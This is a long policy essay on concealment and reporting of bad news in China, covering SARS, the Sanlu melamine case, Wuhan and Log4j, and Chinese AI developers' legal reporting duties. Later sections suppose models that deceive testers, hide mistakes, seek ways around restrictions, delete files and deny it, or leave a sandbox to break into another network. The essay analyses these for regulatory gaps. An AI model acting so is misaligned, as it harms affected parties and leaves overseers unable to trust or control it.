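The Statistics Law already forbade leaders to alter figures, order statisticians to falsify them, or retaliate against those who refused. In September 2024, the national legislature's standing committee amended it to make local governments legally responsible for preventing and punishing falsified statistics, and to raise the fines for companies that supply false data.

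Bans on concealment did little to prevent it in 2003 or in Wuhan, and this one leaves much of the enforcement to governments whose leaders benefit from high figures. Its effect will depend mostly on how often inspectors from outside the province check the data.

Central authorities also publicize cases of data fraud to warn other officials. The number of cases depends on both how many officials lie and what share of them are caught, so it cannot show whether lying is becoming more common. If 100 counties falsify their figures and inspectors catch 10% of them, the public hears of ten cases. If a campaign then halves the number of cheating counties and inspectors catch 40% of them, the public hears of 20 cases, even though fraud has halved.

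The timing of a disclosure can reveal more about officials' incentives than the total amount falsified. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, in the northeast, admitted that local governments there had falsified fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. He had become governor in 2015, so the falsification took place under his predecessors. Admitting it did him little harm and lowered the base against which his superiors would measure him. The correction came once it was in the governor's interest, years after the falsification began.

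## What can Beijing force into the open, and when?

Liaoning's governor corrected his province's figures when it suited him, but the central government does not always have to wait for such admissions. It has several ways to get raw data without going through lower officials who have reasons to distort it. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016), an article in the academic journal The China Quarterly, calls these bypassing strategies. It concludes that they have made the party-state better at gathering local intelligence, though they cannot guarantee the quality of some kinds of data.

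The article appeared three years before the Wuhan outbreak. During the outbreak, local leaders controlled the raw data that the direct reporting system should have sent to Beijing.

### How Beijing gets around local officials

Central inspection teams visit provinces, ministries and large state companies, usually for two or three months. They read files, interview officials one by one, and open a mailbox and a phone line for tips. Beijing picks the head of each team separately for every round, so local leaders have little chance to win him over. The Party aims to inspect every province at least once in each five-year term. If visits came exactly five years apart, the next one would come two and a half years, on average, after a problem was hidden on a random day. Inspections therefore make a concealed failure more likely to come out eventually, but they seldom expose it soon.

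The teams pass evidence of wrongdoing to the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's internal investigator, which has shared its offices with a state supervisory commission since 2018. Its investigators can hold a suspect for months without a lawyer, so they can get answers that an ordinary auditor can't. Local branches used to depend heavily on the Party committees they were supposed to watch. Under reforms that began in 2013, a branch must report corruption leads to the commission above it at the same time as it tells the local committee. A mayor can still learn of a lead but can't easily keep it from reaching the higher commission.

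Workplace accidents have the strictest reporting deadlines. Under State Council rules from 2007, a company's head must report a fatal accident to the county within one hour, and each level of government then has two hours to pass a serious case upward. With three levels between the company and the State Council, Beijing should hear within seven hours. If at least 30 people die, the State Council investigates or appoints a department to do so, and the investigators also examine who, if anyone, delayed the report. But this process depends on the company's initial report, so it doesn't start if a mine owner hides the bodies.

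Beijing has sent environmental inspection teams to the provinces since 2016. They typically stay about a month and collect complaints from residents, who, unlike local officials, have no career reason to hide pollution. The teams pass many of these complaints to local governments to resolve, then monitor the response. Some local leaders have shut factories during the visit, which temporarily cleans the air, so inspectors learn little about normal pollution levels.

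Residents can also complain at any time. Every level of government has a petitions office, and people who get nowhere locally may take their case to Beijing. Local governments have often sent staff to intercept these petitioners, partly because superiors judged local governments by how many came from their area. In 2013 Beijing stopped ranking provinces by those numbers, which reduced the penalty for letting a petitioner through. Cities that run their own telephone hotlines can also block complaints, because they decide which calls to pass on.

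Besides published news, journalists at state media write confidential "internal reference" reports for officials. The state news agency Xinhua has a branch in every province whose staff answer to its head office in Beijing, so a provincial propaganda bureau can keep a story out of the papers more easily than out of these reports. But the reporters still need local officials' cooperation for much of their other work, and they can only report problems they hear about.

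Most of these instruments cover governments and state companies, or depend on an outsider with a grievance. An alarming result in a private AI laboratory's internal test harms nobody outside, so no petitioner would complain. Beijing would have to rely on the company to report the result or on a tip from somebody inside it.

### Sanlu tells the city

In 2008 Sanlu, China's biggest producer of infant formula, did report bad news to the authorities. Some of its formula contained melamine, a chemical used in plastics that makes diluted milk seem richer in protein than it is and damages the kidneys. Sanlu had its headquarters in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, and Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company, owned 43% of it.

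According to a State Council report described by Just Food, Sanlu received its first complaints of sick babies in December 2007, identified melamine in its products in June 2008, and told the local authorities on August 2. Sanlu kept the test result to itself for at least 33 days. The delay before June is harder to judge because, according to Taipei Times (2008), outside firms had tested the formula at one point and found no melamine.

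The city then withheld the news for longer than the company had. RNZ's *Sanlu kept quiet on tainted milk for months* (2008) cites China's state television, which quoted a source in the investigation as saying that city officials waited more than a month before telling higher authorities. They told the provincial government only on September 9.

Fonterra, which had three people on Sanlu's board, says it pressed for a public recall from August 2, the day it learned of the contamination. It did not go to Beijing or the press because, its chief executive said, it wanted "to work within the Chinese system". South China Morning Post's *Officials 'knew of tainted milk for a month'* quotes a Fonterra spokeswoman calling an approach to the city government "established local procedure". A foreign shareholder with no Party careers at stake thus behaved much as a Chinese subsidiary would have, and the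 city could delay for as long as Fonterra followed the procedure.

The city's reasons for delaying are less certain. The Beijing Olympics opened on August 8, six days after Sanlu's report, and The National's *Firm accuses local officials of delaying milk recall* gives the Games as a possible reason. A propaganda directive on Olympic coverage, published by China Digital Times, put all food safety issues off-limits, so an official could expect that no newspaper would expose him that month. But the Games ended on August 24, and the city stayed silent for another 16 days. Local leaders may also have been protecting one of the city's best-known companies or hoping to settle the matter quietly. Most of the accounts that blame the city come from Fonterra, the New Zealand government or central investigators, all of whom had reasons to blame it.

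The news reached Beijing slowly, through New Zealand. NZ Herald reports that Fonterra gave a New Zealand embassy official in Beijing an "informal indication" on August 14. A timeline on the SourceWatch wiki page *Fonterra and the Chinese contaminated milk scandal* adds that this happened at a social function and that Fonterra told the embassy plainly on August 22. The trade minister received a report on August 31. Prime Minister Helen Clark's government says it learned on September 5, and on September 8 or 9, depending on the account, it told its diplomats to warn Beijing. Of the 38 days between Sanlu's report to the city and the formal warning, Fonterra took 20 to tell the embassy plainly and the New Zealand government took the other 18, so officials in a democracy were also slow to pass on awkward news about a valuable trading partner.

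Central authorities reacted as soon as the ambassador contacted senior officials, according to India Environment Portal's *Officials knew of tainted baby milk*. Chinese media reported sick babies on September 10, and all Sanlu formula made before August 6 was recalled the next day. The cut-off date suggests that Sanlu thought its later batches were clean. If so, it had fixed its production within days of telling the city, while families went on using the old powder.

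Once Beijing started looking, it found much more than Sanlu had reported. Tests found melamine in the products of other companies, none of which had come forward. The National had reported more than 6,200 sick babies, and by September 23 RNZ reported 53,000, with four deaths. Much of the rise was probably because parents who had not connected their child's illness with the formula now had a reason to see a doctor.

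The central government may have had some early warning. According to Chinese media reports cited by India Environment Portal, members of the public complained to the national quality inspection agency about a brand of milk powder as early as June, at least 73 days before the recall. The agency could not have learned about the melamine from a few complaints alone, but it received them without any local official filtering them.

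### Counting the days

Defenders of the Chinese system often argue that the state's reach makes up for local concealment. The SARS, melamine and Wuhan cases allow a rough test of that argument. For each case, the table gives the dates by which local officials and a central agency knew of the problem, and the date of the first serious public action. It counts from when officials knew, although doctors or company staff saw the problem earlier.

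| Case | Local officials knew | A central agency knew | Public action | Days until Beijing knew | Days from then to public action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | January 2, 2003 | January 20, 2003 | April 20, 2003 | 18 | 90 |
| Melamine | August 2, 2008 | September 9, 2008 | September 11, 2008 | 38 | 2 |
| Wuhan | December 29, 2019 | December 30, 2019 | January 20, 2020 | 1 | 21 |

If the defense were right, the numbers in the last column would be small, but only the melamine case has a small number. In the SARS outbreak, 90 of the 108 days passed after health ministry experts had reached Guangzhou. In Wuhan, 21 of the 22 days passed after the head of the Chinese CDC had heard of the outbreak.

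These figures are somewhat unfair to Beijing, because it could know that an outbreak existed without knowing how bad it was. Wuhan's narrow case definition kept the evidence of contagion from national experts for much of those 21 days. The count can instead start from the first good evidence that senior people in Beijing understood the danger. For SARS, that is April 7, when the premier was reportedly already talking about the army's failure to report cases. For Wuhan, it is January 14, when the confidential teleconference took place. By this count, public action followed in 13 days for SARS and six for Wuhan, and the time before Beijing understood the danger grows to 95 and 16 days.

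Going by these dates, the defense looks right about what happens after Beijing knows, but the state's reach seems to do little before then. The dating is somewhat circular, though, because leaders who have grasped a danger are most likely to act on it, and historians tend to date their understanding by their actions. Neither set of dates is simply correct.

Both sets show that the state moved very fast once its top leaders decided to act. In 2020, for example, it closed off Wuhan three days after the public announcement. The state's reach shortens the time between a decision and its execution, but not the time leaders take to decide, and it hardly affects how long the news takes to reach them. Melamine was also the easiest decision of the three, because a recall hurt one company and some local officials, whereas an honest statement about SARS or the new coronavirus threatened trade, travel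 and a national political meeting.

An alarming AI model could lead to either kind of case. Withdrawing one company's chatbot would be much like the recall. Admitting that a whole class of models behaves dangerously would embarrass the leaders behind a national strategy, and they might take weeks to do it even if they had heard the news on the first day.

### Does fear of punishment make officials report?

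However, Beijing's power to investigate might have most of its effect before any investigation begins, because an official who expects inspectors to open his files next year will report this year. Scandals would then be the rare cases in which the threat failed. Three scandals cannot refute that argument, because an official who reports on time produces no scandal, and nobody has a count of the food contamination cases that cities reported to higher authorities within a day.

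Some evidence supports the reply. Qing officials hid fewer disasters in their memorials when censors were active in the region and, to a lesser extent, during anti-corruption campaigns. Wuhan's hospitals told local disease-control branches about the first cases within days, which they might not have done before SARS.

The three cases suggest that punishing officials does not reliably deter others from concealing bad news. Five years after the SARS dismissals, Shijiazhuang's leaders withheld a report about poisoned baby formula. Beijing then removed the city's Party secretary, and the head of the national quality inspection agency resigned. Eleven years later, Wuhan's leaders suppressed case reports. Officials in both cities probably knew about the earlier punishments.

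They may also have noticed that dismissal did not always end an official's career. Meng Xuenong, who lost his post as mayor of Beijing over SARS, was governor of Shanxi province by 2008. He resigned that September, in the same week as Sanlu's recall, after a mine-waste dam collapsed and killed more than 250 people. If a dismissed mayor can return as a governor, the penalty for concealment is smaller than it first appears.

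Punishing concealment also works poorly when officials temporarily have more to lose by reporting. In the earlier example, an official loses 2 if he reports a failure and 10 if he hides it and it comes out. If he thinks discovery is 40% likely, he reports, because hiding the failure would lose him 4 on average. Suppose that reporting bad news during the Olympics would lose him 6. He now hides it, although the penalty for concealment and the chance of discovery have not changed. He would report only if he thought discovery was at least 60% likely. In all three cases, a major political meeting or national event fell within the period of silence, and Beijing itself has taught officials to keep such occasions free of trouble.

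Fear of later punishment probably leads some officials to report bad news. The Qing figures loosely suggest that an inspector already in the region deters concealment more than a campaign of harsher punishment. An inspection team that comes once every five years is more like the campaign than the inspector already in the region.

### Alibaba Cloud tells Apache

In the melamine case, a company told the local government, which did not pass the news on. In 2021 Beijing punished a Chinese company that had promptly reported a dangerous fault, because it had told a foreign organization first.

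Log4j is free software that records what a program does, and a vast number of websites, devices and company systems contain it. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in it that let attackers take control of machines remotely. He emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, on November 24. The flaw became public on December 9, according to South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. MIIT, the ministry that collects reports of software vulnerabilities, learned of it from a third party the same day, 15 days after Chen's email to Apache, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba Cloud Suspended In China Due To Failure In Reporting Log4j Flaw* (2021).

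On December 22, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) adds that the ministry would then decide whether to revive the partnership based on the company's internal reforms. MIIT published no statement about the decision. Alibaba Cloud said its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not at first realized how severe the flaw was. It promised to improve compliance. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported much of this.

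It is hard to call this concealment. Only Apache could repair the software for all its users, and security researchers normally tell a product's maker before anyone else. MIIT faulted Alibaba because a foreign non-profit knew of a serious danger to Chinese networks for two weeks while the Chinese government did not. That complaint is reasonable for a government, since early warning helps both attackers and defenders, and Chinese ministries had their own systems to protect.

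### The two-day rule

The rules that Alibaba Cloud seemed to have broken had been in force for less than three months. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued them in July 2021, and they took effect on September 1. Under their main provision, a company that learns of a vulnerability in a network product it provides, whether hardware or software, must report it to MIIT's information-sharing platform within 48 hours. The company must also check the flaw, repair it, and tell its customers how to protect themselves.

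Commentators disagree about whether the two-day reporting duty extends beyond product providers. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, say that it applies only to providers, while network operators must repair flaws they find and everyone else is encouraged to report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also describes it as a duty on vendors. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes it as a duty on network operators. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, read it as covering flaws in products that a company uses as well as those it makes.

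On the narrower reading, Alibaba Cloud had no legal duty to tell MIIT about Log4j, because Log4j was Apache's product. But the company belonged to the ministry's partnership, whose members the government recognizes for their skill in spotting threats, and MIIT may have expected more of a partner than the rules required. The ministry also used a penalty that the rules do not list. Under the rules, a provider that commits a violation and refuses to correct it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the manager in charge faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Alibaba could easily afford these fines. Losing official favor might matter more to a company that wants government customers, though outsiders could not measure how much.

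Other companies could draw two lessons from the case. The first, presumably the one the ministry intended, is to tell MIIT about flaws early even when the rules don't clearly require it. The second is that it can be safer not to look for flaws, since the two-day reporting deadline starts only when somebody discovers one. Alibaba Cloud's engineer had helped protect computers all over the world, and his employer lost a partnership over it. There is no public evidence of how many companies drew the second lesson.

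If the rule had applied and Alibaba Cloud had obeyed it, MIIT would have known of Log4j by November 26, 13 days before it did. This is the best case for compelled disclosure, because the company must report directly to a national platform, with no city government in between as there was in Shijiazhuang. But the rule still depends on the company to send the report. MIIT learned of Log4j from a third party, and could not have punished Alibaba Cloud without that information.

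### Where the reports go

The public may not hear of a flaw until long after it enters MIIT's system. The 2021 rules bar people who discover flaws from publishing them before the provider has a remedy. If they think they need to publish earlier, they must assess the matter with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then decide what to release. They may not share unpublished flaws with any foreign organization except the provider, an exception that would cover Chen's email to Apache. They also need police approval to publish any flaw during major national events.

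Some of these limits protect users. Criminals can exploit a flaw that is announced before a repair exists, so security researchers in other countries often wait too. The clause on national events is harder to defend on those grounds, because a flaw is no less dangerous during a Party congress. The clause turns the silence that local officials kept by habit in 2003, 2008 and 2020 into a written rule.

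According to Cary and Del Rosso, MIIT must share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency team. That team runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a contractor that has worked for the army. Intelligence services can use an unrepaired flaw to break into other people's computers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities that companies and researchers have submitted to the government.

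The evidence for that is mostly indirect. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2022 Microsoft report that found Chinese hacking groups using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a "likely" cause, but they caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The commission and the Atlantic Council also write with American security in mind. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, contrasts China's system in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* with the American government's process for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it holds. That process generally favors disclosure, but American agencies still keep some flaws secret.

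The evidence that the public has learned less is better. After the rules took effect, the emergency team's database published fewer vulnerabilities than before, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in the control systems of factories and utilities. Cary and Del Rosso think the team was probably waiting for the flaws to be fixed. Even if they are right, the state received more reports while outsiders saw fewer.

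The flow of reports can also make companies look more candid than they are. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, to which 151 cybersecurity companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers to do this, and official recognition depends on it. They are probably reporting mostly faults in other firms' products. Nobody will blame them for a hole in somebody else's software, so they gain by reporting, which means r is below zero in the earlier model. Sanlu, by contrast, had to report that its own product was poisonous. A government that receives thousands of reports about other firms' products could easily believe that companies would also report their own failures.

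A company that reports a flaw in its own product also has to worry that the security services may be able to use it against the company's customers until it is fixed. Cary and Del Rosso found that in some cases the rules also help the authorities gain access to a company's internal code. These risks give a Chinese developer with customers abroad a commercial reason to fix a flaw before reporting it, or to record the date of discovery as late as it plausibly can.

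## What must a Chinese AI developer report, and to whom?

Chinese AI developers have other reporting duties besides the two-day rule on software vulnerabilities. China has no general AI law, so these come from rules on online content, network security and data. In all, developers must report unlawful content, security incidents that have done serious harm, and security flaws in their products. None of these rules mentions models that deceive their developers or evade their control. A developer has to report such a model only if its behavior also fits a category that regulators created for something else.

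### Unlawful content and filing before release

The rules written most directly for AI are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 15, 2023. Under Article 14, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the "relevant departments in charge". If users break the law with its service, the company must also report them and take action against them, such as suspending them. The article sets no deadline.

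Most of the content that Article 4 forbids is political or moral, such as inciting subversion, harming the nation's image, promoting ethnic hatred, and obscenity, but the list ends with "fake and harmful information". That phrase might cover a chatbot that lies to users about what it has done, though a regulator would have to stretch it, since it was presumably meant for rumors and false news.

Article 17 also requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. They must do so before launch, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), a guide written by lawyers. A national standard sets out what a safe service should look like. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated both the draft, the Standardization Administration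 of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), and the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The translators noted that the draft mainly aimed to prevent content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. They thought it unclear whether regulators could enforce the final version's stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. An assessment built around forbidden content could easily pass a model that converses politely but misuses its access to a company's files.

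AI companions, which simulate a personality and offer lasting emotional contact, have had their own rules since July 15, 2026. Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC after a major technical change, or when their service reaches a certain size, such as a million registered users. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed, so it could be a useful pattern for a rule on powerful models.

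Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so these rules do not cover unreleased models.

### Incidents that have done harm

The cybersecurity incident rules of November 2025 apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. Article 12, in China Law Library's translation, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a human action or a software defect, so harm caused by an AI agent could qualify, but only after it has happened.

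The rules sort incidents into four levels. Notes by the American law firm Latham & Watkins (*China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*) and the Chinese firm AnJie Broad (*China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2025) explain the thresholds for the upper three, and some of those thresholds appear below. An incident needs to pass only one of a level's thresholds to be placed at that level, and anything smaller counts as "general".

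| What the threshold measures | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss, in yuan | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| People who lose services such as water or power | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
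| Views of harmful content on important official or news sites | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Every threshold measures a consequence, so none depends on how the system behaved or how much worse the outcome could have been. The last row suggests that the drafters were worried about power cuts and also about hacked websites spreading forbidden messages.

The deadline depends on who runs the affected network:

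| Who runs the network | Who receives the first report | Deadline | Time allowed to pass a major incident to the national CAC | Longest time until the national CAC knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy or finance | The department that supervises them, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
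| Everyone else, including most AI developers | The provincial CAC | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |

A company that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first. AnJie Broad's translation of the official form allows 72 hours to report the rest, while China Law Library's translation of the rules allows 24. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must send a full analysis of the causes, the harm and the lessons. The analysis must also say who was responsible, so staff who worked on the system have a personal reason to hope that nobody classifies the event as an incident.

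Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report "general" incidents. Latham & Watkins thinks the text technically requires it. AnJie Broad points out that the official reporting website offers only the upper three levels, which suggests the CAC doesn't expect reports of smaller incidents. AnJie Broad still advises cautious companies to report them.

### Risks that have not yet done harm

Two other provisions apply before anybody suffers harm. Under Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a company that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its network products or services must immediately act to fix them and promptly tell its users and the authorities. Article 10 of the *网络数据安全管理条例*, a regulation on network data in force since January 2025, requires a report within 24 hours if the risk involves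 harm to national security or the public interest.

In AppInChina's English translation of the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, the 24-hour duty applies "in the case of any harm" to those interests, which could mean that the company may wait until harm occurs to report. Latham & Watkins reads the article as covering threats that have not yet materialized. The law firm's reading seems better because the Chinese sentence refers to a risk that the company has discovered.

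These provisions offer the best legal basis for making a developer report a dangerous model early. But they cover security risks, and neither text defines that term with AI behavior in mind. A model that leaks its users' data clearly has a security defect. A model that follows instructions only during testing may have one too, because nobody can predict what it will do after testing, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

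### Where loss of control appears

Chinese officials have written about AI that escapes human control, mostly in documents that create no duty to report it. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the economic planning agency issued opinions on AI agents. According to Legal 500's summary, the opinions state that users may lose control of an agent's decisions and that highly autonomous systems may bypass safety guardrails. They call for clear limits on what an agent may decide alone and for ways to trace its key actions. Because the opinions are a policy document, a company can't violate them as it could a law.

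TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, came closest to an incident rule for AI in September 2025, when it issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. Under the guide, companies should monitor their models, hold drills, grade each incident on a four-level scale and notify regulators of significant ones, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the safety organization Concordia AI. The newsletter divides the incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories and names the same three as examples.

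An AI agent that breaks into a network would be hard to classify under this guide. Its examples of cyberattacks are attacks on the AI service, such as tampering with the model or overloading it. Its examples of harmful content include an AI that explains hacking techniques to a user. An AI that does the hacking itself fits neither description well. According to the newsletter, the guide doesn't mention loss of control. The guide is also a practice guideline with no legal force of its own, although Legal 500 notes that regulators often use non-binding standards to judge whether a company has complied with the law.

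TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes it as focused mostly on near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system. The report proposes eight new standards, one of which could eventually create a separate category for agent failures.

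In spring 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued binding ethics review measures that, unlike the 2023 measures, cover research the public never sees. Universities, institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review their AI projects before work goes ahead. Highly autonomous decision systems also need expert review if they will operate where safety or health is at risk. These reviews let someone outside the project object to a dangerous plan. But alarming behavior usually appears later, in testing, and neither Legal 500 nor the newsletter mentions a duty to report test results to the authorities.

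A general AI law could fill this gap. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and the State Council's plan in May 2026 called for faster work on it. However, Legal 500 reported in mid-2026 that no official draft had appeared. Three groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts, one of which would create a dedicated AI regulator and license high-risk activities. Two state media articles in April 2026 argued that a national law was premature or would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but according to AI Safety in China, it places no new obligations on developers.

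### An alarming test result

If engineers at a Chinese company test an unreleased model and find that it hides its mistakes and looks for ways around its restrictions, the company probably doesn't have to report this to anyone. The 2023 measures don't apply, because the company has not offered the model to the public. The incident rules don't apply either, because the model has harmed no network or data. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law covers products and services that a company provides, and an unreleased model arguably doesn't count as one.

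The answer could change if the company already runs a closely related model as a public chatbot. The chatbot is a service, so the same fault discovered there may count as an "other risk". If the fault also threatens the public interest, the company has 24 hours to report it. But the duty begins only when the company discovers the fault in the chatbot, so managers who would rather not report can avoid testing the chatbot for it. The earlier model of reporting predicted this choice not to look.

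A test can also become reportable for reasons that have little to do with how alarming it is. One of DeepSeek's models brought down internal systems during its development. If a similar crash stopped a computing cluster for six days, at a cost of 1 million yuan a day, the direct loss would be 6 million yuan. That is above the 5 million threshold, so the company might have to report a relatively major incident. A model that completely fooled its testers but broke nothing would trigger no report, even though it could be more dangerous.

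### An agent in someone else's network

Suppose the company's agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another firm's network, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law bans illegal intrusion by any person or organization. Article 18 of the network data regulation bars companies that collect data with automated tools from illegally entering others' networks. This wording fits a runaway agent fairly well. A serious violation of Article 18 can lead to a fine of up to 1 million yuan and the loss of a business license.

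Neither article addresses software that acts without instructions, but a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling hints at how Chinese courts might approach it. In a case about false information from a chatbot, the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and that its provider is liable only if it was at fault. By that reasoning, a developer whose agent broke into a network could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Its own records of earlier warnings would weaken that defense, so the company might prefer not to write the warnings down.

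The victim, which runs the damaged network, has the clearest duty to report the incident. The developer's duty is less certain. The incident rules require a network operator to report an incident once it becomes aware of it, but do not make clear whether this includes harm to someone else's network. They also require the operator to tell the police immediately about possible crimes, but an intrusion that no person intended may not look like a crime.

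Article 14 of the 2023 measures would require the developer to report a user who ordered the agent to break in. It would not apply if the agent broke in on its own initiative, because there would be no user to report. A government worried about loss of control would have more reason to want to know about the second case.

The victim's report may still be the most reliable route, because it goes to the CAC office in the victim's province. If the developer is in Zhejiang and the victim is in Guangdong, the report reaches officials with no stake in Zhejiang's AI industry. For the same reason, Qing officials found it harder to conceal floods that crossed a provincial border.

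This works only if the damage is large enough. An agent that enters a network and copies some files may cause far less than 5 million yuan in losses, and then even the victim may not have to report. The victim also has to be in China, as Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, interprets the rules as covering only incidents within the country's borders. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American company would probably have no duty to report it under these rules, though the American company could make it public.

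Investigators who did learn of an intrusion would have evidence, because Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Both companies' logs should show the agent's connections.

### A flaw in released weights

The 2023 measures regulate services, and a company that only publishes a model's weights does not provide one. According to AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including one employee each from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation encourages innovation by exempting research and the open release of models. They also recommended more caution with frontier models because of possible "extreme risks" from misuse.

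A company that also offers its open model as a chatbot has to treat a flaw in the model as a flaw in the service. It can meet Article 24 by correcting the model on its own servers and telling its users and the authorities. But it can't correct the copies that other people have downloaded, and it may not know who has them. The two-day vulnerability rule might also apply if the weights count as a network product and the flaw counts as a vulnerability. A fault that lets attackers take over a computer would clearly count as a vulnerability, but a tendency to deceive might not.

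Chinese companies that build public services on another developer's model weights become providers and have their own duties to report content and defects. Dozens of companies that did not train a popular open model could therefore report a flaw in it to the authorities. They would have to admit that the flaw affected their own service, but they could blame the original developer, so they have less to lose by reporting than the developer does.

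### What a company risks by keeping quiet

Under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to report an incident or meet its other incident duties first faces a warning and may also be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fines rise with the damage, reaching 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the company and 1 million yuan for the people directly responsible in the worst cases, such as when critical infrastructure loses its main functions. According to AnJie Broad, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue if the incident also violates the law on personal information.

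A company that fails to report a product defect faces a lighter penalty. Under Article 62, if the defect has done no harm and the company then obeys an order to correct the failure, it receives only a warning. For a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, the legal part of P, the penalty for concealment in the earlier model, is therefore close to zero. Sending more inspectors would then do little, and even a small loss from reporting would keep the company silent. The law is strictest about large disasters, which are the hardest for companies to hide.

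Unofficial penalties, like those DiDi and Alibaba Cloud suffered, may matter more. But executives can't predict them, and both companies got into trouble for defying or bypassing a regulator.

According to Latham & Watkins and AnJie Broad, the incident rules offer leniency only if a company reports on time, took reasonable protective measures beforehand, followed its emergency plan and effectively reduced the damage. A company with poor precautions probably has the most to report, but it can't count on leniency if it comes forward.

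The authorities can demand information without waiting for a report. Under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Article 50 of the network data regulation lets inspectors question staff, copy records and examine equipment, and Article 51 lets them order a company to suspend a service that poses serious risks. Article 51 also bars them from collecting business information unrelated to network data security, so a company could object if they asked for a model's behavioral tests. A determined government would probably get the files eventually, but it would first have to suspect that they contained something important. These provisions do not require inspectors to visit AI laboratories regularly.

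### Staff and users who want to report

Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law gives every person the right to report "acts endangering cybersecurity" to the CAC, the police or other authorities. Officials must protect the informant's "lawful rights and interests" and keep their identity secret. The article offers no reward and doesn't specify what the authorities will do if an employer dismisses the informant. Secrecy also offers little protection when few people know the facts. If only four engineers saw a test result, their manager can narrow the source of a report to those four.

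An employee who reports an agent's break-in is clearly reporting an act that endangers cybersecurity, but one who reports that a model lied in a test may not be, and so can't be sure that Article 15 applies. The incident rules also invite individuals to report to the CAC by telephone, email, fax, website or the messaging service WeChat, but only about major cybersecurity incidents, which by definition have already done harm. The rules don't offer a reward, whereas the health authorities now reward people who first report a major outbreak.

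Under Article 30 of the network data regulation, companies that hold data important to national security or the economy must appoint a head of network data security, who has a formal right to report directly to the authorities. Article 28 extends this to any company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, which would include the biggest chatbot providers. But this person must be a member of management, and a manager who reports a failure may share the blame for it, so the channel is only partly independent of the company's hierarchy. The right also covers the state of the company's data security, and a deceptive model may not count as a data security problem.

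The 2023 measures require providers to give the public a way to complain, and Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities as well. In June 2026, according to Legal 500, the CAC opened a dedicated platform for complaints about AI. It followed an enforcement campaign that began in April against companies that had skipped the filing, trained on improper data, failed to label AI-generated content or spread false information. Most complaints will probably concern the same problems.

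Users can't complain about a test of an unreleased model. They are more likely to notice an agent that deletes a file and denies it, or one that contacts a server it shouldn't, but they will probably take this for an ordinary malfunction. The official who reads their complaint may do the same.

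## Have Chinese developers and institutes disclosed alarming model behavior?

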